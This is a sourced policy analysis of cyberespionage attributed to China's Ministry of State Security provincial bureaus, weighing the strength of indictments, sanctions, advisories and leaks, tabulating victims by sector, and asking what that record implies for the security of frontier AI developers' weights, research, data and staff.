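# What the targeting record of MSS bureau hacking implies for frontier AI developers

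## What are the MSS bureaus, and how is their hacking known?

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence service. Founded in 1983, it hunts foreign spies at home and spies abroad, jobs that many countries split between two agencies. It does much of its spying abroad by hacking. Most of the hacking that outsiders have traced to the ministry comes from its bureaus in the provinces and large cities, and from private companies those bureaus hire. Since 2017, governments, especially the US government, have published a good deal about the bureaus' victims, which include aerospace firms, medical researchers, universities and technology companies.

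That record now matters to frontier AI developers, firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These firms keep nearly everything of value on computers. It is hard to say whether the bureaus' past choice of victims gives them reason to expect to be targeted. The answer depends first on who the bureaus are and how anyone knows what they did.

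### The ministry and its bureaus

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* of staff at i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, lists the MSS's duties as domestic counterintelligence, non-military foreign intelligence and some aspects of political and domestic security. News reports often confuse the MSS with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the People's Liberation Army, which has its own spies. In its case against hackers in Hubei province, the Department of Justice alleged that the MSS and its departments sought information on policies that might affect China; military, scientific and technical information; and intellectual property that Chinese companies could profit from.

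Every province has its own state security agency, which is part of both the provincial government and the national system. The agency is called a state security department in a province and a state security bureau in a city with the rank of a province, such as Shanghai or Tianjin. "MSS bureau" here means either. Joske (2023), in *State security departments*, estimates that the provincial agencies together have perhaps ten times as many staff as the ministry itself, and says they carry out most of the system's foreign intelligence operations. When he wrote, governments and security analysts had traced cyberattacks to agencies in Sichuan, Guangdong, Hainan, Shandong and Tianjin, but nobody had publicly attributed one to the central ministry.

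The bureaus differ. In an interview with Kuo (2023), *China's State Security Departments and Nationwide System*, the same researcher said that Yunnan has experience running operations across the border into Southeast Asia and that Jiangsu has a large MSS research unit. He also expected provinces with top technical universities to have stronger hacking programmes, because bureaus often hire locally.

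A target that officers in Wuhan picked for local reasons is poor evidence of a national priority, so how to read the record depends partly on how tightly Beijing controls the bureaus. *The Power Vertical* (Schwarck 2024) describes a gradual centralisation. Before 2000, local party committees appointed the bureaus' chiefs and provided most of their funding. Operations, the part of the budget that the ministry helped to fund, made up about 3.5 percent of one Guangxi city bureau's spending between 1997 and 2004. In 2000, the city bureaus came under their provincial superiors. Around 2016 or 2017, the ministry took over appointments, budgets and oversight in the provinces as well.

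Schwarck concedes that direct evidence for this last step is sparse. He infers it from officials' speeches and provincial reports, and notes that bureaus still sit on local security committees, so they probably still take requests from local governments. Joske, writing a year earlier, thought it was unknown how the ministry controls its provincial agencies. If Schwarck is right, a bureau's targets since about 2017 are a better guide to what Beijing wants than its earlier targets.

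### Officers, front companies and contractors

A bureau's own officers decide what they want and assign the tasks, but the hackers often work for companies. Some of these companies are fronts. The Hubei State Security Department created one in about 2010, with a business licence that described it as a research and technology development firm. Others are real private businesses, and SentinelLABS's *China's Covert Capabilities* sorts these by how close they are to the state. Near the top are trusted firms that carried out specific tasks for officers of the Shanghai bureau. At the bottom is i-Soon, which has poor morale and low-paying contracts and often works as a subcontractor to bigger firms.

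i-Soon is useful for seeing how the market works. According to the indictment, it dealt with at least 43 MSS or police bureaus and charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Sometimes a bureau ordered the hack. At other times i-Soon broke in on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer, so a name on its list of victims may reflect only a salesman's guess about what the state would pay for.

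Recorded Future (2025) also judged it very likely that the MSS and its provincial departments develop tools and distribute them to the people who carry out operations. Prosecutors allege that using outside companies helps the state conceal the bureaus' role in break-ins. An investigator who wants to name the bureau behind a break-in has to prove that hidden connection.

### What the evidence is worth

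The most detailed accounts of particular bureaus come from American indictments. An indictment is a formal accusation approved by a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear the prosecutors' evidence without the defence present. The jury needs only probable cause to believe that the accused committed a crime, a much lower bar than proof at trial. Indictments give dates, names and techniques, but they seldom reveal the intelligence behind them. Trials rarely follow because China, according to Axios' *U.S. indicts Chinese hackers in sweeping cyber espionage case*, is unlikely to extradite the accused. Xu Zewei, whom prosecutors accuse of hacking for the Shanghai bureau, may soon be an exception, since VPNCentral's *Chinese Silk Typhoon suspect extradited to the U.S. over COVID research hacks* reports his extradition.

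A conviction is far stronger evidence than an allegation, since a jury has heard both sides and found guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In November 2021, an American jury convicted an officer of the Jiangsu State Security Department, an MSS bureau, of espionage crimes and of attempting to steal trade secrets, in a case about aviation technology. The verdict settles only the charges against him.

US Treasury sanctions freeze a person's assets and bar Americans from doing business with them. Officials impose them without a jury and may rely on classified material. A sanctions notice shows that the government is willing to accuse someone publicly, but it gives outsiders little to check. It also doesn't always provide independent confirmation of criminal charges. Tucker and Kang (2025), in *12 Chinese hackers and officials charged by U.S. prosecutors*, reported that the Treasury announced sanctions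 on the same day as the Justice Department announced charges over the same hacking. The two departments were very probably drawing on one investigation.

Security agencies also issue joint advisories, which are warnings for network defenders. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Cyber Operations*, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI "assess" that Chinese state hacking is a major threat. Agencies usually use that verb when they keep the grounds for a judgement secret. Advisories are good evidence of how intruders work, because defenders need that detail, but weaker evidence of who ordered the intrusions.

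Security companies see the malicious software and servers that intruders use against their customers. They group similar intrusions under invented names such as APT31 or Silk Typhoon. SentinelLABS warns that these names refer to clusters of behaviour, not to the organisations responsible. The group that Microsoft named Hafnium, and later Silk Typhoon, turned out to involve at least three companies. Government documents also draw on company reports. An FBI affidavit about Volt Typhoon, a group that targets American critical infrastructure, relied partly on Microsoft's research. The U.S. Department of Justice justified this by saying that the FBI had independently verified Microsoft's information.

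Leaks are rarer. In early 2024 someone posted i-Soon's internal documents on GitHub, a code-sharing site, exposing its clients and targets. Employees wrote those chats and contracts for one another, so they had less reason to tailor them to foreign readers, though a hacking firm's sales material will exaggerate its abilities. Leaks are also skewed. Tucker and Kang point out that the i-Soon files mostly concerned governments such as India's, Taiwan's and Mongolia's and held little on the United States. The later indictment, by contrast, listed many American victims.

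Even within one case, it matters which document a claim comes from. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release of 26 August 2026, *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms Operated and Used by China* (2026), named NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate among the victims of hackers employed by a company in Nanjing. *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese* (Vicens and Satter, 2026) reports that the department changed "victims" to "targets" two days later. The department explained that the FBI had made clear in its sworn affidavit that the hackers targeted all the agencies but compromised only some. The attempt on NASA failed because the agency had already patched the software.

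China denies the allegations. When American prosecutors announced the i-Soon charges in March 2025, an embassy spokesman suggested that they were a "smear" and asked for "sufficient evidence rather than groundless speculation". The embassy responded similarly to the August 2026 announcement.

### Four levels of attribution

Sources differ in how precisely they name a culprit, but naming one precisely does not prove the attribution. For example, an indictment may name a bureau on evidence that no court has tested. It helps to sort intrusions into four levels.

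The most specific attributions tie a hacking group to a named bureau. The U.S. Department of Justice, for example, identifies APT31 as a group working for the Hubei State Security Department.

Some attributions are looser and name the MSS but no bureau, as with the Nanjing company. Greig (2026), in *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve*, reports that according to the affidavit the MSS and the army were the main users of the company's tools. The newsletter The Bureau adds that the FBI cites payments from the ministry to the company. Nanjing is the capital of Jiangsu, but the company's location does not show that the Jiangsu bureau was the customer. Because the army was also a client, any single theft may have had nothing to do with the MSS.

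Some attributions name the Chinese state but no specific agency. Microsoft described Volt Typhoon as "a state-sponsored actor based in China", which could equally mean the MSS, the army or another agency.

The vaguest label is "China-linked", for activity that seems to come from China but has no firm tie to the government. An example is the wave of attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers that began on 28 February 2021. SentinelLABS says that a mixture of state-affiliated and criminal groups took part, and that people often wrongly blame the damage on Hafnium, whose own intrusions were earlier and stealthier.

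Attributions can become more specific over time. Hafnium was exploiting Exchange servers in January 2021. In July 2025, prosecutors made public their allegation that two of its hackers had worked at the direction of the Shanghai State Security Bureau.

Delays like this are normal. The main bureau cases became public between 2017 and 2025, but many concern acts that began years earlier. The Hubei indictment, for example, covers intrusions from 2010 to November 2023. Much of the record therefore predates the AI boom that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Events of 2026, such as the action against the Nanjing company, came too late to be part of the pattern, so they are a fair test of conclusions drawn from it.

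### What an AI developer holds

A frontier AI developer has several things that a spy might want, and they are useful in quite different ways.

The best known are the model weights. To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. The resulting weights are the trained model. A trillion of them, stored at two bytes each, take up about two terabytes, which is a lot to copy out of a network unnoticed but fits on a single disk. A thief with the files and enough suitable chips could run the model without the developer's monitoring, train it further for new purposes, and remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests. But the thief would not get the developer's later improvements or learn from the weights how to make the next model.

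Research secrets are the unpublished methods, code, data recipes and experimental results that let others train a comparable model. They include the record of what failed, which saves a rival from repeating the same mistakes. A thief still needs chips and capable engineers to use these secrets. Some of the most valuable ones are short enough to fit in a document or an employee's memory, so a limit on large file transfers would not stop their theft.

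Training data overlaps with research secrets but has a value of its own. Besides text gathered from the internet, it includes material that developers pay for or build: worked solutions by experts, people's ratings of the model's answers, practice tasks with automatic scoring. A thief could train another model on it directly. (Rivals can get part of the same benefit without a break-in by distillation, that is, by training on the answers another company's model gives.)

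Customer data consists of users' conversations, the files they upload, business clients' source code, and account records. It has little to do with building AI, but an intelligence service could use it for ordinary espionage, such as learning what a dissident has been asking about or reading a defence contractor's code.

Hackers could also steal the company's plans and policy positions, such as release dates, chip orders, government contracts, draft comments on export controls, and correspondence with officials. A foreign government could use these to anticipate American policy and prepare its response. Most of this material is in email, and i-Soon priced its hacking by the inbox, so a thief would not need access to the model weights to get it.

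## Which organisations appear in the cases made public from 2017 to 2025?

The table below covers nine hacking cases that American prosecutors made public between November 2017 and July 2025 and that officials or researchers have linked to the MSS. Six of them name a bureau. The victims range from submarine contractors and jet-engine makers to pastors, foreign ministries and games studios. The indictments mostly give examples of victims instead of full lists, so the table shows the kinds of organisation involved but not how many there were. The alleged acts continued into 2023 only in the Hubei and i-Soon cases, and had ended by mid-2021 in the other seven.

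| Case | Alleged acts | Made public | Sectors and victims | Data allegedly taken | Attribution level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou | 2011 to May 2017 | November 2017 | Siemens (industry), Trimble (satellite positioning), Moody's Analytics (economic analysis) | 407 GB from Siemens; at least 275 MB from Trimble; an economist's emails | No government body in the indictment; outside sources disagree |
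| Jiangsu State Security Department | January 2010 to May 2015 | October 2018 | Makers of aircraft engines and engine parts | Information on a turbofan engine | Named bureau |
| Tianjin State Security Bureau (APT10) | 2006 to 2018 | December 2018 | More than 45 technology companies and US agencies; managed service providers and their clients; US Navy | "Hundreds of gigabytes" from the technology targets; personal data on over 100,000 Navy personnel | Named bureau |
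| Guangdong State Security Department (Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi) | September 2009 to July 2020 | July 2020 | Hundreds of victims in defence, engineering, software, drugs, medical devices and solar energy; dissidents and clergy | "Terabytes" | Named bureau, but the pair also stole for profit |
| Hainan State Security Department (APT40) | July 2009 to September 2018 | July 2021 | Universities, disease research, naval contractors, an airline, foreign governments | About 900 files of chemical formulas; submarine and missile data; underwater-acoustics research | Named bureau |
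| Hubei State Security Department (APT31) | 2010 to November 2023 | March 2024 | Defence, IT, telecoms, law, finance and research; officials, parliamentarians, dissidents | Emails, call records and trade secrets; no total | Named bureau |
| i-Soon | 2016 to 2023 | March 2025 | Critics of the Chinese government, news organisations, religious groups, foreign ministries, a state university | Email inboxes and university data; no total | MSS and police; no MSS bureau identified |
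| Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai (APT27, Silk Typhoon) | June 2018 to November 2020 | March 2025 | Defence and technology firms, a law firm, a health system, a think tank, foreign ministries | Emails and internal documents; no total | No agency in the indictment; the US Treasury ties Yin to the MSS |
| Shanghai State Security Bureau (Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu) | February 2020 to June 2021 | July 2025 | Universities and scientists working on COVID-19; a law firm | Researchers' emails | Named bureau; Xu since extradited to the United States |

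Prosecutors state how much data was stolen in only some of the cases, and size is a poor measure of value. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2017) of three Boyusec hackers alleges that they stole 275 megabytes from Trimble, less than a thousandth of what they took from Siemens. But one archive of about 252 megabytes held a hardware design, production costs and a launch timetable for a product that Trimble had spent three years and millions of dollars developing.

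The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) in the Guangdong case gives the most detailed figures. The stated quantities for the first 24 victims in its table add up to about 3.6 terabytes. A third of that, 1.2 terabytes, came from one engineering company and included drawings for high-efficiency gas turbines. The total is larger than the two-terabyte AI model described earlier.

### How firmly each case points to a bureau

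Boyusec's place on the list is doubtful. The indictment does not mention the MSS or allege that the company had ties to any other part of the Chinese state. It charges ordinary theft of trade secrets, which does not require proof that a foreign government benefited. CCDCOE's *Wu Yingzhuo, Dong Hao and Xia Lei indictment (2017)*, a reference entry from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, reports that Boyusec is believed to have been the group APT3 and an MSS contractor. But according to NDTV's *Siemens, Trimble, Moody's Breached by Chinese Hackers, US Charges*, two American officials told Reuters that the company was affiliated with Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the charges do not settle which is right. The targeting of Siemens, Trimble and Moody's Analytics is therefore weak evidence of what any MSS bureau wants.

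Attributing i-Soon's victims to the MSS is difficult because the company served both the MSS and the police ministry. The U.S. Department of Justice counts i-Soon's 43 MSS and police customers together, and the two officers it charged are both police officers. The department places police customers in Chengdu, Shenzhen and Shanghai but gives no locations for the MSS customers. An i-Soon victim is evidence about the MSS only where prosecutors allege that the ministry ordered the hack, received the data or was offered it for sale.

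The link to the state is looser still in the case against Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* describes them as data brokers who broke into networks for money, which Yin wanted for personal purchases. It does not mention the MSS, and the only state connection it gives is a former member of the army whose account paid for some of their servers. Other government documents do connect them to the MSS. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon*, from January 2025, describes Yin as "affiliated with" the MSS and links him to a breach of the Treasury's own network. MCAC's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers*, a copy of the Justice Department's announcement, describes the accused in this case and the i-Soon case together as hackers who acted at the direction of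 both ministries.

Officials and reporters apply the name Silk Typhoon to Yin and Zhou, but it also covers Hafnium, the group to which Xu Zewei allegedly belonged. Prosecutors name the Shanghai bureau only in the charges against Xu and Zhang, so the shared label is not enough to attribute Yin and Zhou's victims to the bureau.

Even the six cases that name a bureau differ in how directly they tie it to the hacking. The tie is most direct in the Hainan case, where three of the four defendants in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2021) are bureau officers who allegedly ran the front company's payroll, training and malware development. Prosecutors charged them with economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. The Jiangsu indictment also charges bureau officers. In the Tianjin case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges only that two employees of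 a local company "acted in association with" the bureau, and it describes no order from an officer. Dark Reading's *Justice Department Ties 2 Chinese Nationals to Notorious APT10 Group* describes them as "belonging to" the bureau, a closer tie than prosecutors alleged.

The Guangdong pair worked with an officer whom the indictment calls MSS Officer 1. He gave Li malware when Li could not break into the mail server of a Burmese human rights group. But the pair also stole for themselves, and once tried to extort money from a company whose source code they had taken. American officials described them as contractors rather than full-fledged spies, according to Reuters' *US accuses Chinese nationals of hacking spree for COVID-19 data, defense secrets* (2020). For many of their victims, there is no way to tell whether the data went to the bureau or to a private buyer.

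### Aerospace and defence

Every named bureau except Shanghai went after aerospace or defence companies. The purpose is clearest in the Jiangsu case. According to the October 2018 indictment, the bureau's officers used hackers, and two employees at a French aerospace manufacturer's office in Suzhou, to get information about an airliner turbofan engine the manufacturer was developing with an American partner. The hackers also broke into firms in Arizona, Massachusetts and Oregon that made parts for the engine. At the time, a Chinese state-owned company was working on a comparable engine. The Jiangsu officer convicted in 2021 was tried in a separate case.

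APT10, the group in the Tianjin case, allegedly broke into seven companies in aviation, space or satellite technology, as well as NASA's Goddard centre and Jet Propulsion Laboratory. These intrusions were part of a technology theft campaign that began in 2006 and reached about 90 computers.

Prosecutors say the Guangdong pair stole 200 gigabytes of data on radio, laser and antenna technology from a defence firm in California. They also say the pair took 140 gigabytes from a defence contractor in Virginia, including files on projects for the Air Force and the FBI and personal data on more than 300 people. An Australian defence contractor lost 320 gigabytes, and a Spanish electronics and defence firm lost about 900. The link to the bureau is firmer for these thefts than for those from the pair's other corporate victims, because the indictment lists information on military satellites, microwave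 and laser systems, and defences against chemical weapons among examples of what they stole for the MSS.

Hainan's hackers concentrated on maritime targets. In November 2017, they allegedly took a Virginia contractor's research on US Navy submarine systems and submarine-launched missiles. Ding Xiaoyang, one of the bureau's officers, had kept in touch for at least five years with institutes that design submarines for a state-owned Chinese shipbuilder. These contacts suggest that the institutes might have received the data, though prosecutors do not trace it to them. The group also entered an American airline's network and stole fire-suppression designs from a company that services aircraft. It first installed malware at the aircraft services company in October 2015, about a month after China's president had promised that his government would not support commercial cybertheft.

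In the Hubei case, the U.S. Department of Justice lists among the targets a maker of military flight simulators in Oklahoma, an aerospace contractor in Tennessee and a research corporation in Alabama. In late 2016, the hackers also broke into another contractor, with offices on Long Island, by entering a subsidiary's network and moving from there into the parent's. Prosecutors do not say what the hackers took from any of them.

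Yin and Zhou's victims also included defence organisations, and Zhou discussed stolen material that he thought concerned an American attack helicopter. The US Navy's criminal investigators, NCIS, found that hackers had targeted contractors that work on flight simulation, unmanned vehicles and electronic warfare and hold more than $710 million in Navy contracts. NCIS concluded that people employed by or associated with the Chinese government "likely" carried out some of the intrusions. This attribution points to the Chinese state but not to a particular MSS bureau.

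### Biomedicine

The Hainan bureau's hackers sought research on infectious diseases. From 2012 to 2017, they repeatedly put malware on the systems of a research facility in California and Florida that was developing an Ebola treatment and vaccine. They searched for that facility by name inside the network of the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency. They also looked for information on Marburg virus and tularemia. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* adds MERS and HIV/AIDS to the targets.

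Prosecutors note that Chinese drug companies were working on the same topics as the Ebola facility and would have benefited. They allege in general terms that the hackers stole Ebola research, but their long list of individual acts mentions only malware at the facility, not specific stolen files. The evidence that Hainan sought biomedical research is therefore stronger than the evidence that it obtained any.

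The Guangdong case is the reverse, with good detail on the thefts but little on who wanted them. In early 2019, Li and Dong allegedly stole from two drug companies, partly through a testing firm that held data for both. The smaller theft, 2 gigabytes from a company in Massachusetts, covered the chemical structure of anti-infective drugs, how to make them, and test results. Prosecutors said a competitor could use this to concentrate on the more promising lines of research without paying for the work that had identified them. The other company lost 105 gigabytes about a treatment for a common chronic disease.

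The pair also took 83 gigabytes of data from a medical device maker, including source code and essential algorithms. The company had hired a Chinese partner to make parts for similar devices but had been careful not to share the code and algorithms with it. The indictment does not identify who received the stolen data.

Guangdong and Shanghai both feature in accounts of hacking for COVID-19 research, but the allegations differ in strength. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* alleges that Li and Dong "probed for vulnerabilities" at companies developing vaccines, tests and treatments. Lawfare summarised this as an allegation that the two had "hacked" organisations fighting the pandemic, including a vaccine developer in Massachusetts, which presents an alleged attempt as a success.

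Prosecutors allege that Xu Zewei broke into the network of a research university in Texas and reported the break-in to an officer of the Shanghai bureau in February 2020. Days later, they say, the officer told him to target the mailboxes of particular virologists and immunologists there. If the allegations are true, this is the clearest example in biomedicine of a bureau choosing individual researchers whose work it wanted.

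The medical victims in the Tianjin case included a drug manufacturer and a biotechnology company, and those in the Hubei case included several research hospitals. Neither indictment explains what the hackers wanted from them.

### Semiconductors

The evidence for semiconductors is thin. The closest match to a chip company in the nine cases is an unnamed victim in the Tianjin indictment, which lists "computer processor technology" among the fields of at least 25 further victims. Prosecutors allege that APT10 got into these companies' computers, but they do not say what the processor company made or lost. One of Guangdong's victims lost circuit board designs, but these were for antennas.

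Most of the evidence for the claim comes from a July 2021 advisory by CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI. It lists semiconductor companies among the targets of Chinese state-sponsored hackers, along with managed service providers, the defence industry, universities and medical institutions. The agencies attributed this activity to the Chinese state in general. They gave no examples of semiconductor victims and did not attribute the targeting of that sector to the MSS.

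Security companies have reported cases without attributing them to a particular MSS bureau. In 2020, the Taiwanese firm CyCraft reported that hackers, whom it judged to be from China, had broken into at least seven Taiwanese chip companies seeking source code and chip designs. It is reasonable to say that Chinese hackers steal chip technology and that American agencies think the state is behind some of it, but the evidence that MSS bureaus do so is three words about one unnamed company.

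### Managed service providers and cloud services

A managed service provider runs computer systems for other organisations, so a hacker who breaks into the provider can often reach its clients. Two bureaus exploited this on a large scale. By 2014, APT10 was breaking into providers around the world. Through a single provider with an office in New York, the group compromised clients in at least 12 countries, in industries including banking, mining, car parts and biotechnology. The indictment gives no figure for the data stolen in this campaign. The "hundreds of gigabytes" that reports often cite for APT10 were stolen in its earlier technology theft campaign.

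The Hubei group allegedly entered seven managed service providers between 2017 and 2019. At one in California, it got into at least 35 devices and used the provider's access to spread malware to 15 servers on as many as seven clients' networks. Those clients included a nuclear power engineering company and three more managed service providers. In 2018, the group also broke into a Norwegian provider, after American lawmakers nominated Hong Kong activists for the Nobel Peace Prize. The hackers later looked up the members of the Norwegian committee that awards the prize.

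Yin and Zhou allegedly used stolen customer passwords to get into a company that hosted email for businesses. The charges do not name any bureau.

"Cloud services" can mean the big platforms that rent out computing power, on which many AI models are trained and served, but none of the nine indictments names such a platform as a victim. The Exchange servers that Hafnium attacked in 2021 were run by the organisations that used them. The evidence is strong for companies that administer other people's systems, where the cases involve two bureaus and many clients.

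### Universities

The Hainan indictment lists seven American universities, most of them with laboratories in maritime research or applied physics. The hackers stole unpublished research on underwater acoustics from one in California. At one in Pennsylvania, they read internal emails and installed malware to steal secrets about autonomous vehicles from a robotics programme. They took over the email account of a laboratory director in Hawaii and used it to send malicious messages to colleagues there and at four more universities. Prosecutors describe only such emails at three of those four. The fourth, in Washington state, held data from nanopores, tiny pores used in reading genetic material, and traces left by the hackers showed that they were looking for it.

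Professors at a university in Hainan allegedly helped manage the Hainan bureau's front company, whose registered address was the university library. They also allegedly helped recruit hackers, as well as foreign-language students to translate what the hackers stole.

The Shanghai bureau was allegedly interested in universities for their virology research. The indictment of the Hubei bureau's hackers does not say what they were looking for. They kept access to a server at a private American university in 2015, and their other research victims include a university in California and a machine learning laboratory in Virginia. In early 2020, i-Soon got into at least 21 accounts at a state research university and copied data from several systems. Prosecutors do not name a customer for the data, so it may not have gone to the MSS.

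Together, the cases are good evidence that bureaus have wanted naval and medical research from universities. They contain much less evidence about other subjects. The robotics programme is the only one of these university targets for which the documents specify something close to computer science.

### Software and technology firms

Eight of the first 24 victims in the Guangdong table made software or games, more than any other type. According to the indictment, the pair took whatever a victim was best known for, which for software companies meant source code. A Massachusetts firm lost 76 gigabytes. A Belgian company lost 142 gigabytes, including code and algorithms for simulating fluid flow. A Swedish games company lost 169 gigabytes, including developer keys and certificates, and a California games company lost the code of an unreleased game. An educational software company lost personal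 data on millions of students and teachers.

Some of these thefts were probably not espionage. Fluid simulation has obvious uses in engineering and weapons design, but an unreleased game is of little use to an intelligence service. Li and Dong also hacked for their own profit, so they more likely stole the games to resell them privately. Whoever ended up with the stolen material, the thefts show that hackers with a bureau's protection could find and take a software company's main asset.

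The Hubei group's technology victims fit a state's interests better. They include a leading supplier of 5G network equipment, a maker of software for industrial control systems, a large California software manufacturer and a provider of multi-factor authentication, the extra check that many services require besides a password. Access to the authentication provider might have helped the group get into its customers' systems, but this is an inference, since the indictment gives only the company's line of business. The Tianjin group allegedly entered IT service companies and makers of communications technology, advanced electronics and factory automation, in addition to its aerospace targets.

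The technology that Boyusec stole from Trimble was for a commercial product with no military use. Whether the theft is a good example of an MSS bureau stealing purely commercial technology depends on Boyusec's link to the MSS, which is disputed.

### Officials, dissidents and foreign ministries

Lists of stolen technology leave out about half of what the bureaus did. The Hubei group, for example, spent years targeting politicians. Between June and September 2018, it sent more than 10,000 emails to senior American officials and people around them, including White House staff, senators from more than ten states, and the spouses of several officials. In 2020, it targeted a presidential candidate's campaign staff. In 2021, it emailed more than 400 accounts linked to the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China, a group of legislators critical of Beijing. The targets included every member of the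 alliance from the European Union and 43 British parliamentary accounts.

These figures measure attempts. Most of the emails contained a tracking link that showed the hackers where recipients were and what devices they used, in preparation for a later attack. Prosecutors describe actual surveillance of far fewer people, including a former member of the Cabinet and an American ambassador in Southeast Asia whose personal email the group allegedly read between June 2022 and February 2023.

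The hacking harmed dissidents more directly. The Guangdong pair gave the MSS the email passwords of a Hong Kong community organiser, a pastor in Xi'an and a former Tiananmen Square protester. They also stole the emails of a pastor in Chengdu, whom the authorities later arrested. The Hubei group infected the computers of at least seven Hong Kong activists in October 2019. i-Soon also targeted newspapers, religious groups and exiles, but prosecutors say the police ordered most of that work.

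i-Soon's link to the MSS is clearest in the cases involving foreign ministries. In June 2018, the company sold the MSS access to several inboxes at Taiwan's foreign ministry. The MSS especially wanted those containing correspondence with the US State Department. In late 2022, a former i-Soon employee tried to sell the MSS inboxes from South Korea's foreign ministry, including one connected with an office in the United States. Some of i-Soon's offers were more speculative. After breaking into an email account at the New York State Assembly, staff offered the contents to several MSS branches and advertised them with a message from members of a banned religious group.

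Hainan's hackers timed some of their thefts to coincide with negotiations. On 10 January 2018, while China was discussing the use of the Mekong River with Cambodia and other countries, they stole files about the talks from a Cambodian ministry. A month earlier, they had taken data from a Malaysian rail company and from a political party that would have had a say in a railway bid. A Chinese state-owned group was then seeking a contract worth billions of dollars from the rail company.

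According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker*, the data broker Zhou Shuai seemed in 2020 to be working from a set of intelligence requirements for the United States, Russia and Western Europe. They covered data on telecommunications, border crossings, public servants, and people in the media and in religious research. The Treasury was almost certain that the requirements came from China's intelligence services, but did not say which. None of the items it mentions is a technology. One broker's list from one year cannot represent the whole system, but it suggests that these services also seek information other than the stolen designs that attract most of the attention.

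### Victims that are hard to explain

The Hubei indictment lists an apparel company and an advertising agency, both in New York, with no reason given for either. The same pages list a financial ratings company, a provider of software for law firms and a firm known for its opinion polls.

Some victims that look odd make sense in the context given in the indictment. In March 2018, the United States put a tariff on imported steel, and China's commerce ministry promised to "fight back". Within hours, the Hubei group registered a web address that imitated one of America's largest steel producers, and it soon had malware on the company's network. The Hainan list includes a Swiss chemicals company that lost about 900 files of formulas. Its products included paints for ships, which fits that bureau's interest in the sea.

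Prosecutors may have left out a similar explanation for the intrusion at the apparel company. The hackers may also have used the company to reach another target, or found it easy to enter. A victim's industry does not always show what the intruder wanted, so one or two unexplained victims in a sector are weak evidence of what a bureau is after.

### What government advisories add

Between 2020 and 2025, American agencies and their allies published several warnings that list targeted sectors. Those that name the MSS mostly repeat sectors from the indictments. In September 2020, CISA warned about hackers affiliated with the ministry and listed the industries that the Guangdong indictment had made public two months earlier. In July 2021, the FBI and CISA released an advisory on APT40 together with the Hainan charges. It mentioned biomedical, robotics and maritime research, all of which are in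 the indictment. These documents are useful to defenders but add little independent evidence about victims. One exception is a July 2024 warning in which Australia's cyber agency and its partners, including the United States, again tied APT40 to the Hainan bureau and described break-ins at Australian organisations.

The broader warnings cover more sectors but are less specific about who was responsible. In May 2020, the FBI and CISA said that hackers affiliated with China were trying to steal COVID-19 research from health, drug and research organisations. The July 2021 advisory that mentions semiconductors is another of these warnings. In August 2025, agencies from more than a dozen countries described intrusions into telecommunications, government, transport, lodging and military networks. They named three Chinese companies that supplied the country's intelligence services, including units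 of both the army and the MSS. Because these companies, like i-Soon, had more than one customer, an intrusion into a hotel or phone company cannot be attributed to the MSS without further evidence.

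## Have MSS bureaus already targeted AI organisations?

Yes, but the public evidence is thin. American prosecutors have tied bureaus to break-ins at at least two places that did AI-related research: a machine learning laboratory in Virginia and a university robotics programme in Pennsylvania. They do not identify any AI technology stolen from either. More recent incidents have involved AI companies and the people around them. American intelligence officials link one of these incidents to the MSS, and investigators link two to China. The rest have no known Chinese connection.

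| Incident | When | Who was behind it | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning laboratory in Virginia | Between 2010 and November 2023 | Named bureau (Hubei) | Hackers got in; no data mentioned |
| Robotics programme at a Pennsylvania university | December 2014 to August 2016 | Named bureau (Hainan) | Hackers read internal emails; no specific theft of technology listed |
| Alleged spy close to Nvidia's chief executive | Reported November 2026 | MSS, according to US intelligence officials | Nvidia says no secrets were compromised |
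| SweetSpecter's emails to OpenAI staff | May 2024 | China-linked | OpenAI says it blocked them |
| TA419's emails to AI policy experts | February 2026 onwards | China-linked | Fewer than ten targets; no known theft |
| Listening device in an OpenAI meeting room | September 2026 | A Saudi employee, according to prosecutors; no state role proven | OpenAI found no sign that he took weights, code or customer data |
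| Stalking of Palantir staff | Reported November 2026 | A Russian suspect | No known link to China |
| Job applicants with false identities at Anthropic | Disclosed in 2026 | Unknown | No known theft |

### The laboratory in Virginia

The only evidence for this break-in is a phrase in the U.S. Department of Justice's Hubei indictment, which lists "a machine learning laboratory based in Virginia" among organisations that the bureau's hackers "gained access to" between at least 2010 and November 2023. That is a stronger allegation than targeting, but prosecutors do not name the laboratory, date the intrusion or mention any stolen data.

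The missing date matters because the field changed greatly over those 13 years. A machine learning laboratory might have been teaching software to sort photographs or detect fraud in 2010, but could have been training large language models by 2023. An intrusion early in that period would be weak evidence that the bureau wants what a frontier AI developer has today.

The motive is also unknown. The hackers may have wanted the laboratory's machine learning research, or they may have wanted any military work it was doing, since they also broke into many defence contractors. They could have reached the laboratory through another company, as they reached the clients of a managed service provider in California.

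The indictment shows that the group chose some victims carefully. In December 2014, two of the hackers kept an encrypted list of 12 American organisations, which they researched during 2014 and 2015. The group ran campaigns against those organisations until at least 2018, when it sent tracking emails to four of them. Prosecutors do not name the 12, but if the laboratory was among them, that would be much better evidence that the bureau wanted something from it.

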